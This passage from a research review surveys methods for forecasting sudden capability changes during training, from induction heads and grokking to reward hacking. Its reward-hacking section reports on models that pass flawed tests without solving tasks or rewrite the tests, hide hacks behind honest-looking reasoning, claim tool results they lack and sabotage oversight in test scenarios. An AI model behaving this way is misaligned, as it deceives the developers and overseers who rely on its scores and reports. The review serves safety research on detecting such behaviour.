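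Fixing the attention of a previous-token head hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Fixing everything the first layer has to do, including passing on the token's identity, cut the time to the sudden change from 200,000 steps to about 75,000. The plateau largely disappeared only when a single component was left to learn, and the loss then fell smoothly. The circuit had three such components: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the current token to that information, and copying the label to the output. Each was easy to learn once the other two were in place.

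These results explain how an early precursor and an abrupt last step can occur in the same run. A previous-token head can form first because it is useful for other predictions. Matching and copying bring little benefit until both work, so the ability still arrives suddenly. Dong accepts a similar sequence for real language models, in which useful parts form early and only the last step is a joint event. The estimated β for Pythia, about 0.23, suggests that this step is not very demanding. At that value, requiring one more part makes the wait only 1.26 times as long, compared with more than 11 times in the parity task. Dong concludes that circuit formation in real models is not a blind search.

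Whether the last step is random as well as sudden remains in dispute. The random-step and steady-growth accounts both predict a plateau, a sharp fall in the loss and a collapse when a part is removed. The length of the final wait can help distinguish them, because a memoryless wait would vary widely from run to run. In Howe's 30 runs, the median lead was 975 steps and every lead was between 825 and 1,125 steps. If the wait were memoryless with the same median, only about 11% of leads would fall in that range. The alarm goes off while the previous-token head is still weak, so part of the wait is the time that head takes to grow, but any random step after that must have been short. These results favour the steady-growth account for induction in small transformers.

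The shape of the attention function may also matter. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a one-layer network that has to copy the previous token, which is the first half of the induction circuit. With ordinary softmax attention, spreading attention evenly and attending to the previous token are two separate solutions. As training data increases, the best solution jumps from even attention to previous-token attention, at about 300 training examples in their set-up. With linear attention, the change is gradual. Gopalani and Hu's main network used linear attention, so the steady rise in their attention measure may not carry over fully to standard transformers.

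This analysis concerns the amount of data, not the number of training steps, and it describes the solution that the data favour, which training may not find. If the previous-token head does form abruptly in standard transformers, detecting it would still help forecast induction, but the head itself might form with little warning.

### Does variation between seeds rule out forecasting?

Baherwani and colleagues describe abilities in Pythia as arising randomly, because models that differ only in their seed acquire them at very different times. They also found that networks with more attention heads learned their artificial tasks better, and suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently. Dong presents the Pythia forecasts as a counterexample to this claim of randomness and to the work of Lavie and colleagues, which Dong reads as saying that emergence under softmax attention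 is intrinsically unpredictable. But Lavie and colleagues' theory predicts how much data the change requires, so the change can be predictable even if it is sudden.

Calling the onset of induction "random" can mean two things. Onset may vary between seeds, and so be unpredictable from the training settings. It may also depend on chance events late in training, so that no earlier measurement in the same run would reveal it. Baherwani and colleagues' data support the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. In Howe's 30 runs, onset also varied by seed, yet the previous-token head revealed the order of onset about 975 steps ahead.

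The previous-token head does not necessarily set the timing. Some runs may learn everything more slowly, which would delay both the precursor and induction. The loss threshold ranked the runs just as well, which fits this explanation, and Dong found that networks that were slow at one stage of a task were usually slow at the next (a correlation of 0.89). Even if a shared pace is the only link, the precursor can still be used to forecast induction, as long as that pace doesn't change between the alarm and onset. The forecast would fail in a run where the precursor forms but induction cannot.

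The effect of context length on timing also depends on the setting. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that with ordinary text, longer contexts reduced the number of training steps needed. A longer context gives a network more positions to search, but in real text it also provides more tokens per step and more repetition to learn from.

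Nobody has yet applied Howe's method to variation as large as Baherwani and colleagues observed. Their measure of onset, a correct answer to one particular prompt, is also further removed from the previous-token head than Howe's copying advantage. Dong's results on a more complex skill, learning to label new items from a few examples in the prompt, suggest that a circuit's formation is a weaker guide to when a behaviour will appear if the behaviour is further removed from the circuit. Induction heads formed by step 1,000 in Pythia models with 410 million, 160 million and 70 million weights. The skill appeared at about step 3,900 in the largest of these and at about step 12,400 in the middle one, and it had still not appeared in the smallest when training ended at step 143,000.

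## Reward hacking: internal signs before the behaviour

Howe and Dong knew which circuit to look for, but nobody has worked out a circuit for many of the behaviours that developers would most like to predict, including reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on an imperfect test while failing the real task. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. For example, if the score is the share of tests that the model's code passes, code that interferes with the tests can score as well as code that solves the problem.

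Detecting reward hacking late does more harm than detecting grokking late in modular addition. Grokking is harmless, and it shows up immediately in accuracy on unseen examples. With a flawed test, the score developers watch rises whether the model is solving problems or cheating, and training reinforces every hack that succeeds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the scoring model. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and in five of the six runs where it appeared, use of the hack grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

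Learning to hack can also make a model misbehave in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI model that had learned to hack about 80% of the time on coding tasks also became more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to sabotage oversight in test scenarios. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) notes that penalising the hacks a monitor catches may teach the model to hide them.

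### Three abilities, measured in three ways

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, investigated what a model learns before it starts hacking often. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model with 14 billion weights, but also trained other models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The model practised on 3,200 programming problems, and its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test suite. This suite had three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. They measured the true score with a complete suite, which did not affect the reward. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

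Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities:

- **Judging correctness:** giving a clear verdict on whether a program solves the task.
- **Predicting the test:** working out what a limited test would accept or reject.
- **Reasoning about the gap:** identifying a specific way for a program to pass the test while failing the task.

They measured each ability in three ways. Two other language models read the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems and scored it from 0 to 5. The researchers also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked it a direct question about each ability, and the same two language models scored its answers. Finally, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered. For each ability, they averaged the activations for answers that scored 4 or 5 and subtracted the average for answers that scored 0 or 1. The difference is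 a direction, and the activity along it at any checkpoint is the internal score.

The direct questions revealed more than the written reasoning, which omitted about a third of the exploit explanations that the questions drew out. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute saw a more extreme version of this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open models on tests with the same three kinds of weakness. Some models hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt, especially when training penalised them for drifting from the original model.

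### What came before frequent hacking

The three abilities crossed a fixed threshold in the same order whether Beigi and colleagues used activations or direct questions:

| Ability | Step, from activations | Step, from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about the gap | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, when the hack rate had reached 25% for two evaluations in a row. The rate later levelled off near 65%. The pass rate on the flawed suite climbed to 86%. On the complete suite, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

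The name of the first ability is slightly misleading, because the judges scored how clear and well argued a verdict was without checking it against test results. A confident wrong verdict could therefore score highly. At step 40, after this measure had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and the model identified 74% of the hacks as wrong.

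The model also did not have to understand an exploit before using it. In an example that Beigi and colleagues trace through training, the model mistook a hack for a proper solution and submitted it at step 40, about 60 steps before reasoning about the gap crossed its threshold. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found something similar after training the open model GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of the model's successful exploits followed reasoning with no exploit-related words, compared with 16.7% at a later one. Early hacks may therefore be accidents that the test rewards, and the model may learn to explain the exploit partly from them. Such an explanation could still warn of frequent hacking, but it would not precede the first hack.

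### How far the score forecasts later hacking

To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the direct questions into one score, the share of the fixed hacks on which the model's answers rated at least 4 for all three abilities. On average, this score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the score was 0.15, and about 20 steps away when it was 0.55.

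A rising hack rate is itself a warning, so the score has to add something to it. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by their current hack rate and their score, and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

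Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. The score therefore contains information about later hacking that the current hack rate does not.

However, the table does not control for training step. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with a high score are probably later in training and so closer to the onset of hacking. If most runs began hacking at about the same step, the training step alone might have predicted onset nearly as well. The table also covers only the checkpoints it was built from. Howe fixed a forecasting rule for induction and tested it on new runs, but Beigi and colleagues did not do this for hacking.

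Deng and colleagues show how much data such a test might need. They collected 325 runs on coding tasks and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Onset varied substantially between repeated runs with the same settings, and a model that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach it sooner. An internal score would have to improve on forecasts like those from their simulator, which uses only behaviour and tracks the chance of a correct, hacking or other attempt on each problem. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-weight model under eight new training set-ups with an average error of 11.3%.

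### Knowing how to hack and doing it

The score measures whether a model can explain a hack, not whether it will use one. To separate the two, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. When the reward came from the complete test suite, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding even though the model now rarely hacked.

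The high score still indicated behaviour that the model could quickly resume. After 80 steps with the complete suite, the researchers brought back the flawed one, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 to develop the first time. In other copies, they repaired two of the three weaknesses. Hacking shifted to the remaining one, and the model's ability to explain that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting the weakness more often.

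Differences between models also support this. An 8-billion-weight Llama model trained to follow instructions had a higher final score than the main model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% against 65%). The direct questions are also about how a program might get past a limited test. A more capable model might answer them well before any reinforcement learning because it is good at reviewing code. Its score would then start high and have little room to rise before hacking began.

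### Evidence that hacking depends on the directions

Beigi and colleagues removed the activation directions for all three abilities from the model, which lowered its hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions had a smaller effect. Accuracy on coding problems without the flawed test fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction linked to coding success cut it to 44%. Adding the three directions increased hacking.

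Removing the directions turned some hacks into ordinary failures. It also reduced the number of honest programs that passed the flawed suite but only part of the complete one. Beigi and colleagues therefore conclude that the directions affect how the model responds to a test in general, and they do not present removing them as a remedy without side effects. As with Nanda and colleagues' ablations, the result does not show that growth along these directions during training caused the hacking.

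The directions are also a much less precise description than a reverse-engineered circuit. In modular addition, restricted loss measures a calculation that researchers could write down. Here, researchers know that activity along a direction correlates with certain answers, but not which components produce that activity or how it leads the model to write a hack.

### Hindsight and false alarms

The activation scores have the same hindsight problem as restricted loss. Beigi and colleagues took the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common, and applied them unchanged to earlier checkpoints. The score crossed its threshold at step 96, but nobody watching the run could have computed it at that point. Directions from an earlier run might work on a new one, but that would need a separate test.

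A developer could ask the direct questions during training, because they don't require a later checkpoint. But they do require a collection of known hacks, and a developer can often repair a known weakness, so the harder case is a weakness that nobody has noticed.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) avoids most of the hindsight by deriving a "shortcut" direction from pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to coding. Reinforcement learning left this direction almost unchanged in two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. Activity along it rose together with the hack rate when the models could rewrite their own tests and stayed level when they could not, so the runs without that access serve as a check for false alarms. But the paper reports no lead time between the rise in activity and the rise in hacking. The earliest sign was in the models' behaviour. Both tried to rewrite the tests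 from the first step, failed, went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps, and then found a version that worked.

Beigi and colleagues report no comparable run in which hacking was impossible from the start. The closest case is a model with 1.5 billion weights, which ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, but it may have been too weak to answer the questions. The copies trained with repaired tests had already learned to hack, so they cannot show how the score would change in a model that never had the opportunity. Honest programming practice might also teach a model to judge programs and predict test results, which would raise at least two of the three measures. Golechha and colleagues showed that capability-blocked runs are practical by training comparison models in the same way but with the weaknesses disabled.

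EleutherAI did include models that never learned to exploit tests. It gave its model a few words of exploit-minded reasoning to continue from, and used the results to estimate how likely the model was to exploit a test unprompted. The trend in this estimate over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which a type of exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. With only the first two checkpoints, the separation was good but not perfect. But most of the ten came from models trained on unrelated material, which made them easy to tell apart. EleutherAI considers the task too easy to show whether the method would work in real reinforcement learning. Some models may also give few chances to test a warning. In related experiments, EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless asked to look for hacks.

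### Training that produces broader misbehaviour

Beigi and colleagues also tested their checkpoints on questions unrelated to coding. The rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers rose with the hacking score (a rank correlation of 0.87), and the score began to rise about 45 steps before the rate did. Both grow during training, so they may share a cause. Golechha and colleagues found a less consistent link. Models that had learned to hack misbehaved severely in some evaluations but little in others.

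Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or false medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features, and found one that was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced such answers.

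When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking, which scored 0% on the same test. The feature is therefore a more sensitive indicator than the behavioural test. But the researchers compared separate models after training on different mixtures, so the result doesn't measure lead time within a single run.

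In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues followed the change over time and reported a sharp internal transition linked to the change in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this transition in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They trained a small set of added weights and measured how sharply the weights' path turned at each point by comparing the direction of change over the five steps before it with the direction over the five steps after.

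The path turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but this did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar turn stood out when the model became misaligned again. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues compared a turn from a set-up with a single small adapter with misalignment scores from a set-up with many, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. Even so, an internal transition that does not recur when the behaviour does would be a poor basis for an alarm. Turner and colleagues reported a correlation between the internal transition and the behaviour, but a correlation doesn't show which came first.

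## Forecasts that do not need a known circuit

Researchers know of no circuit for reward hacking, but they can at least name it and write questions about it. For many other capabilities of large models, they know of no circuit or precursor, and sometimes have no warning that the capability is possible. Howe, who used a known precursor to forecast induction, lists this as the first obstacle to forecasting in frontier models.

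Two kinds of method don't require a known circuit. Some track signs of internal change during a single training run, whatever the network is learning. They can show that something is changing, but often not what. Others use existing models to predict what a new model will be able to do. They can do this before anyone has trained the new model, but they don't identify when a capability appears in a particular run.

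### How freely the weights can move

The local learning coefficient measures how much room the weights have to change without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity that matters less. For a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is ¼. If the weight has no effect at all, λ is 0. A lower coefficient means a flatter region. Ordinary curvature, the second derivative, is zero in both of the last two cases and so can't tell them apart.

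Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from a checkpoint and repeatedly nudge the weights at random, while also pulling them towards low loss and back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a constant. In a flat region, many nearby weight settings also have low loss, so the estimate is low.

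Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run into five stages, at the points where the coefficient levelled off, and then looked for matching changes in behaviour and attention. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. The two parts of the induction circuit formed in separate stages, previous-token heads in the third and induction heads in the fourth, even though the coefficient contains no information about induction. Runs with other seeds divided in similar ways.

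The theory behind the coefficient comes from Bayesian statistics. Given n examples, a region of weights becomes more probable as

n · (loss) + λ · log n

gets smaller. With few examples, a flat region can win despite a higher loss. As n grows, the loss counts for more, and the preferred region can switch suddenly. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 5 higher. It becomes the preferred region at about 4,200 examples. Training a network isn't Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy.

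Hoogland and colleagues also identified the stages only after training, by smoothing the finished curve and finding where its slope was close to zero. During a run, an observer could not be sure that a plateau had ended until the coefficient started changing again. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. A change in the coefficient also doesn't show which capability the network has gained. Hoogland and colleagues recognised the induction stages only because they knew which attention heads to measure.

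### Spectral warnings

Spectral measures use the eigenvalues of a matrix, which describe how much something varies in different directions. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, applies one to a network's activations. Yang fits a simple clustering model to them, without affecting the network's training, and asks when several clusters would describe them better than one. If all the cluster centres start at the same point, moving them apart improves the fit when

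(largest variance of the activations in any direction) / (variance assumed within a cluster) > 1.

If the activations have a variance of 6 in their widest direction and the clustering model assumes a variance of 2 within each cluster, the ratio is 3 and the cluster centres separate. The calculation is label-free, meaning it doesn't use the task's correct answers.

In a network learning modular arithmetic, the ratio had passed the threshold by step 100, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to change. A signal this early in training is little help in predicting when the network will generalise. On Yang's account, crossing the threshold only makes reorganisation possible, and weight decay determines how long it takes. The delay was proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, and none of three networks without weight decay generalised. If those three also crossed the threshold early,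 as the theory suggests, the signal would have been a false alarm in all three.

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived another set of spectral warnings and applied them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signals, so it is hard to know how useful the warnings would be during a training run.

### Warnings from ordinary training statistics

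The easiest signals to obtain are numbers that developers already record. Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would grok. Howe points out that this method does not predict when grokking will happen. The wait may be very long, and the method covers only this one kind of transition.

Reward hacking may also be predictable from ordinary statistics. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues that predicted future hacking from the reward model's uncertainty, the model's drift from its starting point and the diversity of its outputs. The forecast had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time, a randomly chosen case that led to hacking scored higher than one that did not. The AUC does not measure how far ahead the forecast was made or the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold.

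### Splitting the loss to find hidden changes

To find changes that an average loss hides, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways at once: by example, and by the direction in which the weights move. Between two checkpoints, the loss on example x changes by approximately

Σ (b · g) (b · Δθ), summed over the directions b,

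where g is the gradient of the loss on x and Δθ is the movement of the weights. Their method, called POLCA, adds a small correction for curvature.

Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in each of two directions. If the gradient is −2.0 in one and +1.9 in the other, the movements change the loss by −0.20 and +0.19. The total is −0.01, so the loss on this example barely changes even though each movement had a large effect on it.

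Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. For each direction, they added up the changes in each example's loss over the whole run and grouped the examples whose curves had similar shapes. They tested this method, called POLCA, on a 9-million-weight transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves roughly separated them by position, but not by whether they needed a carry. In the purest of these groups, 51% of the digits needed a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's purest group. About 36% of POLCA's groups had their sharpest change after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

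Unlike Naidu and colleagues' probes, POLCA did not require the researchers to look for carries in advance, although they still had to label the digits to see what the group had in common. In a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase.

POLCA can suggest what to monitor in a future run, but in this form it doesn't forecast anything in the current one, because it groups curves that cover the whole run. It also drops directions along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, and dates each change by finding the sharpest acceleration in the finished curve.

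A second obstacle is the computing resources needed for frequent checkpoints and repeated estimates of the network's curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method only on small models. They suggest that directions requiring less computation might work, and random directions still produced a group with 90% carries. But only 3% of the groups from random directions had a late, hidden change, so the choice of directions matters for finding changes that don't show in the loss curve.

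### Expert routing in a larger model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger network, OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Researchers can record which experts handled a text without having to work out what those experts do.

Li and colleagues computed two measures from these records:

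- **Pathway distance** compares the experts used for two texts. For each text and layer, they rank the experts by routing weight and keep the top ones until these account for 70% of the total. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text's list into the other's. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and another uses 3, 1 and 4, that layer adds one replacement.
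- **Pathway consistency** measures how similar the router's choices for one text are in neighbouring layers.

Li and colleagues computed both measures on training texts whose loss had already settled at a low value. The routes for different texts still grew more alike and became more consistent from layer to layer. They interpret this as the model replacing text-specific processing with shared processing. The trend was strongest in the early layers, but in the last layer the routes became more varied.

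They then compared the measures with benchmark accuracy in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy across the four domains |
|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.98 to −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |

These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of a single run, and Li and colleagues included only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Over such a period, anything that changes steadily will correlate strongly with accuracy, including the number of training steps. The results suggest that routing can track an improvement that is already under way, but they don't show that routing changes before accuracy does.

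Some of the evidence for a delay also results from the method itself. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so accuracy within each group was bound to jump at that step. They counted a text as memorised only if its loss stayed close to its value at the final checkpoint, which is unknown until the run ends.

The comparison with grokking is also loose, because OLMoE passed through its training data roughly once. A low loss on a text therefore doesn't mean the model had seen it many times, or even at all. The measures also depend on the router. Li and colleagues hope to build an equivalent for models without experts, but have not yet done so.

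### A test on 466 grokking runs

Most of these signals have never been tested on runs designed to make them give wrong forecasts. Howe tests several signals in this way, using 466 runs from earlier grokking experiments. Some of the networks were transformers learning modular arithmetic, and others were simpler networks learning to classify MNIST digits. Chou and colleagues found that features got worse during the delay in this kind of MNIST set-up.

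In many of these runs, Howe had either encouraged a particular structure in the features or held the weight norm fixed. These interventions changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100, so the runs can be used to check whether a warning still works when the training recipe changes.

#### Warnings that failed after an intervention

Forecasting worked well when the recipe stayed the same. The best method for the MNIST networks combined several measures, including the weight norm. On seeds it had not been fitted to, its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and it gave no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. In a test on new runs, with the predictions fixed beforehand, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

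Howe then fitted the methods to ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead from the weight norm fell to zero. In the ordinary runs, the norm had tracked the timing of generalisation well. Howe's interventions held it at values where ordinary networks never generalise, but these networks generalised anyway, so an alarm set to go off when the norm reached its usual level gave no warning.

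The combined method also failed, because the intervention disabled the measures, including the norm, that had helped it avoid false alarms on ordinary runs. A simpler probe of the features alone still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms because features can look promising in a network that never generalises.

Howe kept the advantages of both methods by combining the feature probe with a range of norms in which generalisation is possible. The range came from earlier experiments on how grokking works, not from fitting the alarm to past runs. The combined alarm had a median lead of 12,400 steps, 53% of the delay, with no misses. This is encouraging for grokking, but the method depended on understanding the mechanism, and researchers lack that understanding for most capabilities of large models.

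#### Thresholds and look-alike runs

Thresholds fitted to the digit networks did not work on modular arithmetic, or vice versa. A developer therefore could not assume that an alarm threshold calibrated on one convenient task would be right for another.

On modular arithmetic, no method kept false alarms within the 5% limit. Some networks had developed all the structure that the measures detect but were blocked from generalising. They showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before onset, so any threshold low enough to flag the successful networks also flagged the blocked ones. Swaroop's networks with partly random labels were similar.

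#### The 34,200-step warning

The benchmark's most striking result, a lead of 34,200 steps from a label-free spectral probe, held up in an initial validation but failed a later confirmation test. Howe wrote down the conditions for that test and then trained new runs, in which the probe raised alarms in networks that could not generalise. Howe examined individual runs and found that the probe was responding mostly to the intervention, not to the approach of grokking.

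If an intervention changes a network's eigenvalues and also makes grokking more likely, a probe can separate successful runs from unsuccessful ones by detecting the intervention. If the intervention is present from the first step, the probe can respond long before grokking and so appear to give a very early warning. The spectral warnings of Yang and of Hennick and Corlouer need the same sort of confirmation before anyone can rely on them.

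### Forecasting from smaller models

Before training a model, a developer can use smaller models to forecast what it will be able to do. Measures taken within the training run can't help at that point because there are no checkpoints yet.

Barez and colleagues summarise one such method, developed by Snell and colleagues (2024). It relies on fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of one task. A model that is too weak to do a task may manage it after fine-tuning, so the ability appears in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how far the point at which an ability emerges shifts with different amounts of fine-tuning data, and fitted a curve that they call an emergence law. With this law, they could predict from small models alone whether a capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

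This forecast requires a named capability and training examples for it, so it can't predict a capability that nobody has thought to test. For a hazardous capability, suitable examples may be scarce, and fine-tuning on them creates a model with that capability. Extrapolating to four times the computing power is also fairly short-range if the next model uses ten times as much as the last.

Biderman and colleagues (2023) forecast whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training data, using either smaller, fully trained models or early checkpoints of the model itself. They argue that misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The same reasoning may apply to hazardous capabilities, but only if the response to an alarm is cheap, unlike stopping a large training run.

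### The order in which skills appear

If different models learn skills in the same order, the skills a model already has are a clue to what it will learn next. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 tasks and public checkpoints of models from four families. The models had 410 million to 13 billion weights and had trained on different data. The tasks included copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and doing arithmetic in several steps. Thirty-eight of them combined simpler tasks, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals.

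For each model, Liu and colleagues recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%, then compared the orders in which the tasks appeared. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to strings. Translation came later, and many combined tasks came last or never appeared. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In three cases, all of which involved picking out a first letter, the combined task appeared before both components.

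The agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. The average correlation was 0.86 with a threshold of 50% accuracy, but fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score. A weak model's best score is low, so it can reach half of that score very early without being able to do the task.

The order is also much coarser than the timing of a single transition. The checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, whereas induction in Pythia appears after about 2 billion. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order, so part of the agreement may arise simply because the same tasks were too hard for several models.

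#### Predicting a task from its neighbours

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity could predict how it learns a combined task. They represented each task by a function vector, which for most of the models was the average internal activity just before a correct answer. They then predicted accuracy on the held-out task at step t as

w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …,

where a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the model's accuracies on other tasks at the same step. The weights w depend on how similar the function vectors are, so tasks that the model represents alike tend to get similar predictions.

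Over 26 combined tasks, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, the average prediction error was 1.7 percentage points for translating French words into English in capitals, and 6.8 points for translating English words into French in capitals.

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a prediction can score well if its curve has the right shape but the wrong height. When Liu and colleagues made predictions from only the simple tasks, R² for the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error also rose, from about 10 percentage points to 24. Knowing how a model learns the components was therefore not enough to predict how well it would combine them.

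Even the accurate predictions give no lead time, because the formula estimates accuracy on the held-out task at step t from accuracy on other tasks at that same step. This could still save a developer from running every test. Researchers compute the function vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could not compute one for a task that the model cannot yet do at all. Before fitting, Liu and colleagues also discarded tasks whose accuracy barely changed, mostly ones that stayed near zero, so the test can't show how often the method would predict a capability that never develops.

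The stable order in which skills appear is more promising as a forecast. A developer could track which skills have appeared and treat the next ones in the usual order as likely to follow. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule, but they did not test this on a new run.

#### Between models and within a run

A developer can use an emergence law to predict whether a planned model is likely to have a capability, in time to change the plan. The order in which models learn skills can suggest which capabilities will come early. But neither can distinguish between runs that differ only in their random seeds, which requires measurements from the runs themselves.

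### What developers monitor

Liu and colleagues write that developers follow pretraining mainly through the overall loss and periodic behavioural tests such as the MMLU benchmark. Scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of data, can predict the overall loss before a run begins, but Barez and colleagues point out that they don't predict sudden changes in individual capabilities.

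Barez and colleagues discuss forecasting from internal signals, but none of their examples involves a developer tracking a circuit measure during a frontier training run. Developers may do this without publishing it, in which case outsiders have no lead times or false-alarm rates for judging the results.

Howe notes that a frontier developer has only one run of each model and no capability-blocked version for comparison, so it can't measure typical lead times or false-alarm rates. Smaller models could provide some of this evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The researchers did this as a safeguard, but models trained this way could also serve as capability-blocked runs.
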